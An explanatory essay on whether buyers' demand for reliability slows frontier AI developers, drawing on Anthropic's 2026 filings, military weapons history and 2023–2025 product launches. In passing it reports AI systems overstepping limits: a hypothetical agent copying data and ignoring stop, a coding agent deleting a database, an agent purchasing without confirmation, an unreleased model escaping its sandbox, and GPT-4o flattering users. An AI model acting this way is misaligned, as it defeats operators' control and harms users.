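# Whether demand for reliability restrains racing among commercial frontier AI developers

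## What would it mean for demand for reliability to restrain a race?

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. People inside and outside these companies worry that competition for customers makes them move faster and test less than they otherwise would. But commercial pressure might also restrain them, because a product that fails costs somebody money, and customers, insurers and courts might make rushing expensive. A similar argument about the military holds that armed forces hold back weapons they cannot control, because a failed weapon endangers their own side.

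### What frontier developers sell

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed its accounts in October 2026, when it applied to list its shares on the stock market. Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay per use, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. They pay by the token, a small chunk of text that the model reads or writes. The company also sells subscriptions and uses the models to build a chatbot, a coding agent and an agent for office work. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human input.

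Anthropic took in $13.06 billion from per-use sales and $3.22 billion from subscriptions in the first half of 2026, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an article on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. These categories don't exactly separate companies from individuals, since some subscriptions are company plans and a lone programmer can pay per use. Still, business buyers (companies that pay for a model or agent to use in their own work or products) clearly matter more to Anthropic's income than people chatting at home. Google and Meta depend less directly on such buyers because they earn most of their revenue from advertising.

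### Reliability, controllability and safety

Reliability is how consistently a system does what it is meant to do, across repeated runs and changed conditions. Controllability is whether the system stays within the limits its operator sets and can be stopped. Safety is broader than either. A safe system is unlikely to seriously harm anyone, including people who never used it.

Suppose a firm has an agent repair software errors overnight. The agent may edit only one folder and must leave the customer database alone. It is reliable, because it repairs the errors every night, even when the engineers rename files or word the request differently. But nobody controls it. Every night it also copies records out of the database to make the repairs easier to check, and it keeps running for some minutes after an engineer presses stop. An agent that managed the repairs only half the time, but never left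 its folder and stopped immediately when told to, would be controllable but unreliable. An agent that was both reliable and controllable could still be unsafe if its owner used it to break into other firms' computers.

The overnight agent could score well on published measures of reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety, by which they mean only that failures have limited consequences. They measure consistency of outcome by running each task many times and computing (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

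Compliance, the share of tasks in which the agent breaks none of its set limits, affects only the safety score, which is 1 − (1 − compliance) × (average severity of the violations). Severity runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a grave one. The overnight agent breaks a limit every time, so its compliance is 0. If each violation is of medium severity, at 0.5, its safety score is 0.5. The violations don't change its overall reliability score, which averages only consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of that average because, they argue, averaging would hide a rare catastrophe, and they treat safety as a separate hard constraint. A buyer who looked only at the overall score could still rank the overnight agent near the top.

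Two of the incidents they cite are failures of control. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database against its instructions, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works in a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Both hurt the customer, who had reason to complain. The case is harder when an agent oversteps in a way that helps the customer and hurts someone else, because a customer who wants only reliable results has no reason to complain.

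### Racing to release and racing to develop

A developer races when it develops or releases AI sooner, or with less testing, than it would if it had no rivals. A monopolist might also hurry because its customers are impatient, but that would not be racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an essay on the contest to build AI that matches humans generally, describes racing as a willingness to give up some safety for competitive advantage. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) instead describes a technological race as a competition in which the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first.

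Their paper, written while all three worked at OpenAI, explains how such a prize can reduce safety. If one company spends less on testing and moves faster, its expected place in the race improves and its rivals' places get worse, which gives the rivals a reason to cut their own testing. The race doesn't need a finish line, since companies may try to stay ahead of one another indefinitely. But the argument does need a first-mover advantage, meaning extra market share or profit from releasing before a rival. Askell and colleagues admit that this advantage may be weak or absent in AI, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its experience of the market.

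Some behavioural evidence suggests that rivals change how much risk people accept. In the laboratory game reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players responded to their opponent's last move and their own position, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The players had no customers or lawyers, so the result is weak evidence of how strong the effect is inside a company.

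Developers can compete to put products in front of customers (a release race) or to build the more capable model, whether or not anyone outside the company can use it (a development race). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the usual form of a release race: a competitor announces a breakthrough, and the others rush out their own releases and cut planned safety evaluations short. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a development race, in which teams that hope to gain wealth or power from a system take risks to build it that society would consider irresponsible.

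Demand for reliability can delay a model's release without slowing development, because a developer can use the model internally before releasing it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's share prospectus to mean that its core business plan is to use AI to help build the next AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Suppose buyers grow so wary of faulty agents that a developer holds back its new model for three months of extra testing. The developer loses sales, but it can use the model during those months to write code for its successor, so the development race can continue at the same pace or faster.

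A developer can also slow its work on new models in ways that customers would not notice directly. In late 2026 Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. It kept selling its existing models during the delay, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The company also announced that it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained, frontier-advancing model for research on future ones, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

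Commercial pressure probably influences what developers release more easily than what they develop, since buyers use only what a developer sells. But unreleased models can also do damage. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after one of its unreleased models escaped its sandbox, the closed environment for testing it.

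### From a failure to a delay

According to the restraint hypothesis, when a system fails and someone bears a loss, that loss returns to the developer as lost sales, higher insurance premiums, damages or fines. The developer then waits, or tests more, before its next step. A developer that expects such a loss may also test more before any failure occurs.

The economics of product safety gives the chain respectable support. Askell and colleagues explain that if companies and buyers both know how safe a product is, buyers avoid a dangerous one or pay less for it, and its seller also risks a damaged reputation, lawsuits and heavier regulation. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. The most plausible explanation, according to Askell and colleagues, is that regulation, liability and the market already make these companies pay for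 much of the harm they cause. The hypothesis is that something similar holds, or could hold, for frontier AI.

The chain can break at any link. First, somebody has to notice the failure and trace it to the system. Buyers cannot inspect a large neural network for faults, and its maker may not understand it well either. Buyers can wait and see which products fail, but that is poor protection against irreversible failures.

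Then it matters who bears the loss. Three groups may do so:

- business buyers, such as a firm whose agent deletes its database;
- users, who may be a buyer's employees, a buyer's own customers, or private subscribers;
- third parties, who neither built, bought nor used the system.

Business buyers and subscribers can cancel, but third parties have no contract to cancel and depend on the law, regulators or public anger. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 Volkswagen recall of more than 8,000 cars with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. Economists use the term "externality" for the part of a harm that whoever causes it does not bear. Externalities are the plainest way for the chain to fail, because the developer never bears the loss.

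Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, finds the same gap in Anthropic's prospectus. In his opinion piece *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026), he writes that the prospectus lists catastrophe, lost jobs and rogue agents as things that could cost Anthropic money, but does not count the harm the company's products could do to everyone else. The omission is unsurprising, because a prospectus exists to warn investors. But it does show that a company accounts for harm to others as the chance that it will have to pay for that harm.

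How much of the cost of a failure reaches the developer depends on whether it comes through lost sales, insurance or damages. Lost sales seem to reach the developer fairly directly. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time, and that five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Losing a few customers could therefore hurt. Insurance is a less certain route. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that the insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Damages are also limited because a court cannot collect more than a company has, so a developer may give too little weight to the worst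 outcomes.

Part of the loss may also fall on other companies. Anthropic warns investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that harm its business, even if its own models were not at fault, as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If careful rivals share the punishment, a careless developer doesn't bear the full consequences of its carelessness, and the rivals have a reason to want common rules.

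Even a developer that bears the full loss from an unreliable model may not delay its release. It has cheaper options, such as warning users, shifting the risk to buyers by contract, or releasing a quick patch. Delay is also expensive. Anthropic has signed contracts for computing power worth up to $807 billion, by the tally that Muppidi and Hirsch cite, and where it cannot cancel, it pays whether or not it uses the capacity. The incentive to delay has to outweigh the combined cost of unused capacity and sales lost to rivals.

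### What counts as restraint

A pressure restrains a developer if it causes the developer to delay or cancel a release, withhold a feature, or slow development. The possible responses to a pressure form a five-step scale.

| Step | What the developer does | Which race it slows |
|---|---|---|
| Repair after release | Fixes a product that customers already have | Neither |
| Restricted access | Admits only chosen customers, or withholds a feature | Release |
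| Delayed release | Brings the product out later than it would have | Release |
| Cancelled release | Never brings the product out | Release |
| Slower development | Pauses or slows the training of models or the research behind them | Development, and often later releases |

Even thorough repair after release does not count as restraint, because the developer still released the product on the date set by the race, and customers found the fault. Easy repairs may even encourage racing. A developer that can patch a product within days loses little by releasing it early, and buyers who accept the patch get some reliability without slowing any developer down. Each of the other four steps temporarily keeps something from being used or built.

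The steps are only roughly in order of severity. A two-week pause in training may set a developer back less than cancelling a product. A slowdown can also be partial. While Anthropic's pretraining was on hold, smaller-scale research at the company continued and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). By September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had each taken steps such as releasing models to select partners first, slowing some releases and pausing some training, but "neither is stopping", Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

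A developer can race and still be restrained by demand for reliability. Suppose it would release a model in September if it had no rivals, and in March if rivals were its only concern. Buyers worried about reliability persuade it to wait until May. It still releases the model four months earlier than it would without rivals, but two months later than it would without pressure from buyers. An observer sees only the May release, and a delay alone doesn't prove that buyers caused it. The developer may have run short of computing power, or the model may not have been ready.

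The training delays of autumn 2026 show that the same step on the scale can have different causes. OpenAI held back training in September after an internal model got round its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Anthropic called its own delay proactive and said that no incident had prompted it. Neither explanation, as Lotz reports them, involves a lost customer, an insurer or a fine. These explanations are not conclusive, because a chief executive would rather attribute a delay to principle than to a nervous client. Mowshowitz also remarks in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that circumstances sometimes compel Anthropic's decisions in ways that are not obvious.

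Some competitive pressure towards caution comes from recruitment rather than from buyers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. By his account, those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice, and customers sometimes have a similar effect. A developer that lengthens its tests to attract engineers has slowed down, but not because of demand for a reliable product.

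*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly argues that competition does not always reduce safety, since liability and the benefits of reliable systems can alter the outcome, but that any effect on testing or release dates has to be established in the particular setting. Useful evidence would include an internal plan with an earlier release date, a complaint or claim that came before the change, or a rival that had less to lose from failures and released on schedule. Such evidence is scarce. A list of announced delays will miss some real restraint, because a developer that quietly adds a month of tests at a bank's insistence leaves no public trace, and it will include delays that had nothing to do with customers.

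## Does a military's need for controllable weapons slow their fielding?

If demand for reliability restrains any buyer of new technology, it should restrain an army. Soldiers may die if a weapon hits them or doesn't work when they depend on it, which is a worse loss than the database a firm might lose when its AI agent fails. The failure also wastes the mission, and a strike on the wrong target could widen a war that political leaders wanted to contain. A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do therefore has good reason not to field it until it can be controlled.

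The need for reliable, controllable weapons does restrain armed forces to some extent. Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security think tank, writes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that militaries have strong institutional reasons to field robust and secure systems. Equipment built to military specifications often tolerates harsher conditions than commercial equipment, even when that makes it larger, heavier or harder to use. Scharre also expects militaries to want effective control over their own forces. If machines fight faster than political leaders can decide, leaders may struggle to limit or end a war.

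### Why militaries still cut testing

Scharre nonetheless expects competition to weaken this caution. He doesn't think there is an AI arms race in the usual scholarly sense, which requires an abnormally fast rise in rivals' military spending. He cites an estimate that US defence spending on AI research and development was $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7% of the defence budget. But even without an arms race, a military can cut its testing if it believes, rightly or wrongly, that a rival may field something first.

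Political scientists call the underlying problem a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, and they respond in kind. In 2016 Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-highest official, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that were faster, even if they decided badly. Both sides might prefer to keep people in charge but still automate for fear that the other will. Scharre gives a precedent from the First World War. Germany developed chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas, and as a result both sides suffered more and neither gained much advantage.

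Militaries also tolerate more harm to their own people than the argument for restraint implies. More than 5,000 US service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, and accidents accounted for nearly 32% of all deaths in the US forces over that period. According to Scharre, militaries regard deaths in training and testing as tragic but unavoidable. Officers therefore weigh a dangerous fault against the capability they want, and may accept the fault.

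The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, crashed four times during its development and killed 30 service members. Government investigators found that schedule pressure had led the programme to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. That hazard later caused the crash of April 2000, which killed 19 people, but the Pentagon continued with the aircraft.

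The Osprey programme is good evidence that an organisation will skip tests even when its own people will be on board. It is weaker evidence that rivalry causes this, because the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign competitor. Scharre cautiously argues that competition makes the problem worse, mostly by reasoning about incentives. He thinks that without competition, militaries might field AI systems with more or less satisfactory safety, though some accidents would still happen.

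His account also explains why even an organisation that takes failure seriously can fear it too little. Nobody at the Pentagon knowingly accepted that the Osprey would kill 30 people. The accident rate of a new technology is unknown until people test or use it, and officials who want the technology may persuade themselves that the risk is small.

A slow bureaucracy does not guarantee good testing either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

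Scharre notes that a company gets constant feedback from its market, while a peacetime military rarely sees how its equipment performs against a real opponent. This difference favours commercial restraint, because a software buyer may discover within days that an agent ignores instructions. An army may discover such a fault only in the first week of a war, as the US Army did in 2003.

### The Patriot shootdowns

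The Patriot is a US Army missile system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on the system for the Army from the late 1970s, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how the Army's attitude to the automatic mode changed.

When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode because the mode was unreliable. The contractor had adapted it from Safeguard, an older system built to stop a nuclear missile attack at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would be hostile. The Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among many friendly aircraft, and its software handled ambiguous objects badly.

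That restraint lasted until the Gulf War of 1991. Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army left the war convinced that the system worked. It then reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 on the dangers of automated air defence and urged the developers of the system and its training to be cautious, without success.

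Operational tests had also shown that the software sometimes mistook one kind of flying object for another. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an internal Army review, reports that software upgrades did not fully correct the problem and that warnings about it did not make it into crew training. Instead, the Patriot community taught its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question.

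During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. Both men aboard died. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the Patriot crew had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire.

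Both inquiries found that the Tornado had been misidentified, but they emphasised different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that American investigators blamed a failure in the Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, and concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. In Britain, the defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the incident had no single cause. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the British report also criticised the Patriot's criteria for classifying targets, its rules of engagement, its firing doctrine and its crews' training.

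After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before the system fired, so they had crews keep their launchers on standby, which let the system stay in automatic mode without firing. This safeguard failed within the same campaign. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. He either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries below him were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 that was flying where the ballistic missile was supposed to be.

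The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then imposed a much harsher restriction. It withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. Ballistic missiles usually arrive too quickly for that, so Hawley thinks the order effectively took the Patriot out of the war. The units fired nothing more, and luckily Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles. In January 2017 the Air Force still held the authority for every Patriot shot.

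The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, explained how a largely successful system could do this. The Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. A largely automatic system designed for heavy missile attacks was badly suited to these conditions. The Patriot was reliable at its main job, but its commanders had poor control over what else it shot at, and the panel recommended giving operators more control.

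The panel also found that the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises before the war. The panel was puzzled that there had never been enough support to fix the fault properly. The aircrews at risk were American and allied, so concern for one's own side should have led to a repair.

Two of the eleven US Patriot engagements in the war hit friendly aircraft, and the U.S. Army (2004) reported modifying hardware, software and tactics in response. But according to Hawley's review, similar errors were still far too common when the Army tested software meant to correct the faults of 2003. The request to release that software mostly did not address the problems with crew performance and training that the test had exposed.

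Harm to its own side can lead a military to restrict a weapon quickly and severely, but in this case that happened only after three deaths. The restrictions changed how crews could use a system that had been in service for nearly two decades. Tests, exercises and near misses had already revealed the same faults, but that evidence had not been enough to keep the automatic mode switched off.

### The rules on review and testing

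The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Its guidelines are meant to make failures less likely and less harmful. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an adaptive opponent. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review when the military need is urgent.

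When the Pentagon issued the 2023 version of the directive, Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for it, told reporters that it set requirements but did not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). The revision added a decision flowchart for officials and a working group to guide programmes through the process. Experts told Breaking Defense that these additions were helpful and imposed no major new limits on development. A clear procedure may even speed up fielding, since programme managers who know what reviewers will ask can prepare.

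Hawley's experience gives some reason to doubt how much such rules achieve. Air-defence systems like the Patriot had long been required to be under "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. He writes that officials considered the requirement met if a person was sitting at the controls. The waiver is another weak point, because a military is most likely to call its need urgent when it fears that a rival is ahead.

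The 2023 version of the directive may soon be replaced, if it has not been already. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office. The deadline fell in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement by early October, although it could have issued one without making it public.

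At least one person in this process has made the argument from harm to one's own side. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risk that a rapid rewrite would pose to American service members, allies and partners. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce that risk if the new version shortened testing, accelerated fielding or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. His questions identify the right danger, but the letter alone cannot prevent the military from fielding a weapon.

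### The strategy of January 2026

Hegseth had already told the department to put speed ahead of caution. On 9 January 2026 he signed three memoranda that together set an "AI-first" agenda to be carried out at wartime speed, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary for defence contractors. In the strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, he described military AI as a race that speed would win. He wrote that the department must accept that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...".

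He did not define alignment. AI researchers generally use the word for whether a system pursues the goals that people intend, so his sentence seems to cover controllability as well as ordinary reliability. He claimed that being slow is worse than having poorly aligned systems, which is the judgment Scharre had feared a perceived race would produce.

The memorandum turns this judgment into procedures. It lists test and evaluation, along with certification, contracting and hiring policies, among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate where they inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly may waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law. The board could perhaps waive parts of Directive 3000.09, which is departmental policy, though the memorandum does not mention the directive. Officials must also report every month on how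 fast the leading projects deploy their systems.

Hegseth wants the department to be able to use the latest frontier models within 30 days of their public release, and he makes this a primary criterion for future purchases. Because the 30 days start at public release, a developer can spend three more months testing a model beforehand without missing the deadline. But the rule leaves the military little time for its own testing, and its demand for the newest model gives developers a reason to keep producing new ones.

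Some of this haste carries little physical danger, because the strategy covers chatbots for the department's three million staff as well as battle management. Hegseth also wants frequent experiments and rapid feedback, which could expose faults earlier than a single test at the end of a long programme. Hawley himself criticised the traditional process for leaving most evaluation until it was too late to change the design. Faster trials would be an improvement if the people running them could still stop a system that failed.

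Fielding weapons quickly can arguably also protect soldiers. Drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, which reported Hegseth's 30 September announcement of a new command for autonomous warfare. An army that waits two years for a perfectly tested defence against drones may lose more people than one that fields an imperfect defence now. Concern for its own troops can therefore lead a military to delay a weapon or to rush it, depending on whether its officers are more afraid of using the weapon or of going without it.

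The Pentagon applied this reasoning to counter-drone systems in autumn 2026. Officials who approve them must treat delay as an operational risk and explain any refusal in writing, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The policy says it does not authorise compromises to the safety of the public or service members. Reusing sound test results is sensible, but it is hard to decide when two uses are the same. The Patriot's designers borrowed an automatic mode from another missile-defence system, and the difference in surroundings mattered a great deal.

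### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The January strategy also brought the Pentagon into conflict with Anthropic, one of its suppliers. Hegseth gave the department 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to its contracts for AI services. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, an article in Arms Control Today, describes the Pentagon's response in February and March 2026 as unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

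Anthropic argued that its models were not reliable enough for weapons that choose and attack targets without a person involved. If that is correct, the company was protecting the buyer's own soldiers, as well as anyone else in range, from a product that might fail.

The Pentagon argued in the January memorandum that it must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". On this view, the law and the military's own rules decide how soldiers may use a tool, and the company that sells it gets no further veto. The position has some merit, since a commander who relies on a model in combat would not want to discover that its maker had forbidden the next step. The Pentagon also had its own directive on testing, so permission to use a model in an autonomous weapon did not mean that it would do so immediately.

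The dispute is partly about what counts as an autonomous weapon, a term that has no settled meaning, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. According to the CSIS analysis, the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. One of Hegseth's leading projects would build AI agents for work from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the sequence of steps that ends in an attack. A model could do most of that work and leave the last decision to a tired officer with a few seconds to check the result. A ban on fully autonomous weapons might not cover such a system, even though Hawley's account of the Patriot suggests that the officer's control could be nearly worthless.

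The restraint hypothesis predicts that a cautious buyer will hold back a hasty seller, but in this case the seller was the cautious one. Anthropic wanted to withhold a use of its product because of reliability, and the Pentagon punished it for doing so. The Pentagon objected to this limit even though it has more to lose from a failed weapon than almost any business has to lose from failed software. Courts may decide whether it was entitled to act as it did, but their ruling would not change what it wanted.

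That counts against the simple assumption that buyers who bear the consequences of failure will demand caution, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon is indifferent to reliability. A buyer may care deeply about whether a product works and still insist on judging that for itself, especially if it believes it understands the risks of combat better than a software company does. The surveillance half of the dispute was not mainly about reliability, since a model that worked perfectly would be more useful for watching citizens.

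The dispute also did not slow either of the races among developers. Anthropic restricted what one customer could do with its models, which at most counts as withholding a feature, and did not have to delay a model or slow its research as a result. The restriction would protect soldiers only as long as the Pentagon could not get a comparable model elsewhere. If a rival accepts the clause, the military gets its autonomous weapon and Anthropic loses the contract.

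Businesses have less reason than the Pentagon to accept an unreliable AI system in a hurry, because they don't face an enemy who may kill their staff if they wait. They also can't use government power to pressure a supplier that refuses them. But a company that believes its competitors are gaining from AI agents may reason much as Hegseth does about rival armies, and decide that an imperfect agent now is better than a dependable one next year.

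## Did worries about reliability slow the product launches of 2023–2025?

Worries about reliability rarely slowed the best-known AI launches of 2023–2025. Companies usually released products on schedule, learned of faults from the public and fixed them within days or weeks. In the two large exceptions, Microsoft delayed Recall, a feature that records what a person does on a PC, by about ten months, and Apple delayed a smarter version of its voice assistant, Siri, by about a year and a half.

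### The first chatbots

Google was fairly cautious before ChatGPT. It let the public try its chatbot, LaMDA, only in limited demonstrations. In December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, told staff that Google had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because wrong answers carried more reputational risk for it, according to CNBC. His reasoning closely matches the restraint hypothesis, but Google soon became less cautious. On 6 February 2023 it announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, and gave it to a small group of testers.

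Google's advertisement for Bard contained a wrong answer about which telescope first photographed a planet outside the solar system. Reuters (2023) reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value on 8 February. The public had not yet used Bard, so the loss fell on shareholders.

Investors had other reasons to sell Google's shares, so the large fall can't be attributed to unreliability alone. Reuters also blamed a disappointing company event and fears that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. Microsoft's demonstration of its own chatbot the day before had contained errors too. The researcher Dmitri Brereton pointed them out a week later, and Microsoft's shares suffered no comparable fall. Investors probably cared at least as much about Google's competitive position as about Bard's error about the telescope. Google opened Bard to users in the United States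 and Britain on 21 March, about when it had said it would.

Microsoft unveiled its chatbot, Bing Chat, on 7 February. Early users soon posted strange conversations with it. In one, the chatbot described itself as perfect and never wrong, according to TweakTown's *Microsoft slaps limitations on Bing Chat after AI produces concerning answers*. In another, it urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. Ten days after the unveiling, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions and each user to 50 a day, according to TechHQ's *ChatGPT*.

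The limit did Microsoft little harm. In *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft explained that very long chats could confuse the model, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. It began loosening the limit within days, to six turns per conversation and 60 a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*. By 8 March users had ten turns and 120 a day, Digital Trends (2023) reported.

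Microsoft confirmed that month that Bing Chat had been running on an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release under its own name until 14 March. A customer had therefore made the model available to the public before its developer did, although Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor and so not a typical buyer.

### Products repaired after release

Google added an image generator to Gemini, Bard's successor, in February 2024. When asked for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 or of America's founding fathers, it drew people of races that made no historical sense. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The results offended many users and embarrassed Google but caused customers no obvious financial loss. On 22 February, Google stopped the system from drawing people. It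 began to restore the feature in late August, about six months later, starting with paying subscribers.

Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people for a long time, even though the fault injured nobody. It could tolerate the suspension because the rest of Gemini still worked and few people chose a chatbot for that feature.

Google responded differently when the fault was in its search engine. In May 2024 it began showing American users AI Overviews, AI-written answers above the ordinary search results. Some of them recommended putting glue on pizza or eating a small rock every day. Such advice could have hurt people who followed it, but the famous examples mostly produced jokes. Google kept the feature running. Its head of search, Liz Reid, wrote on 30 May that the company had made more than a dozen technical improvements, including limits on answers drawn from satire and forum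 posts. By October Google had extended AI Overviews to more than 100 countries.

OpenAI had clearer warning of a fault before it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users reported that it supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat (2025). People who had asked ChatGPT for advice while distressed or angry were most at risk.

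OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's decision to release a model update. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update because the users in the trial liked it.

OpenAI had added a training signal to GPT‑4o based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks this helped weaken the signal that had kept flattery in check. The restraint hypothesis depends on customers wanting reliability and pushing developers towards it. Here, customers' immediate preferences pushed the other way, because people enjoyed an unreliable adviser. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI later said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

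OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, and on Monday began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours. It also promised to let problems with reliability, deception or personality block future launches, even when user trials looked good. Until then it had mostly used its tests of hallucination (the invention of false facts) and deception to track progress rather than to block releases. If OpenAI kept that promise, a failure after one launch could have delayed later ones, though outsiders could not easily tell.

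Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, caused plainer harm to third parties. On 8 July 2025 it published antisemitic posts, praised Hitler and abused named people, some of whom were not in the conversation. xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text. The company later said that a change to the code around the model, active for 16 hours, had made Grok imitate extremist posts by X users.

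xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, on the night of 9 July. Five days after that, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar contracts for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Officials had presumably been negotiating since before the posts appeared, so the contract doesn't prove that they thought the incident unimportant. But neither the launch nor the sale seems to have waited for xAI to show that it had fixed the problem.

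### Less time for testing

The clearest reports of racing are about the period before release. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the model's tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The tests took place, and no one has linked a particular injury to the short schedule.

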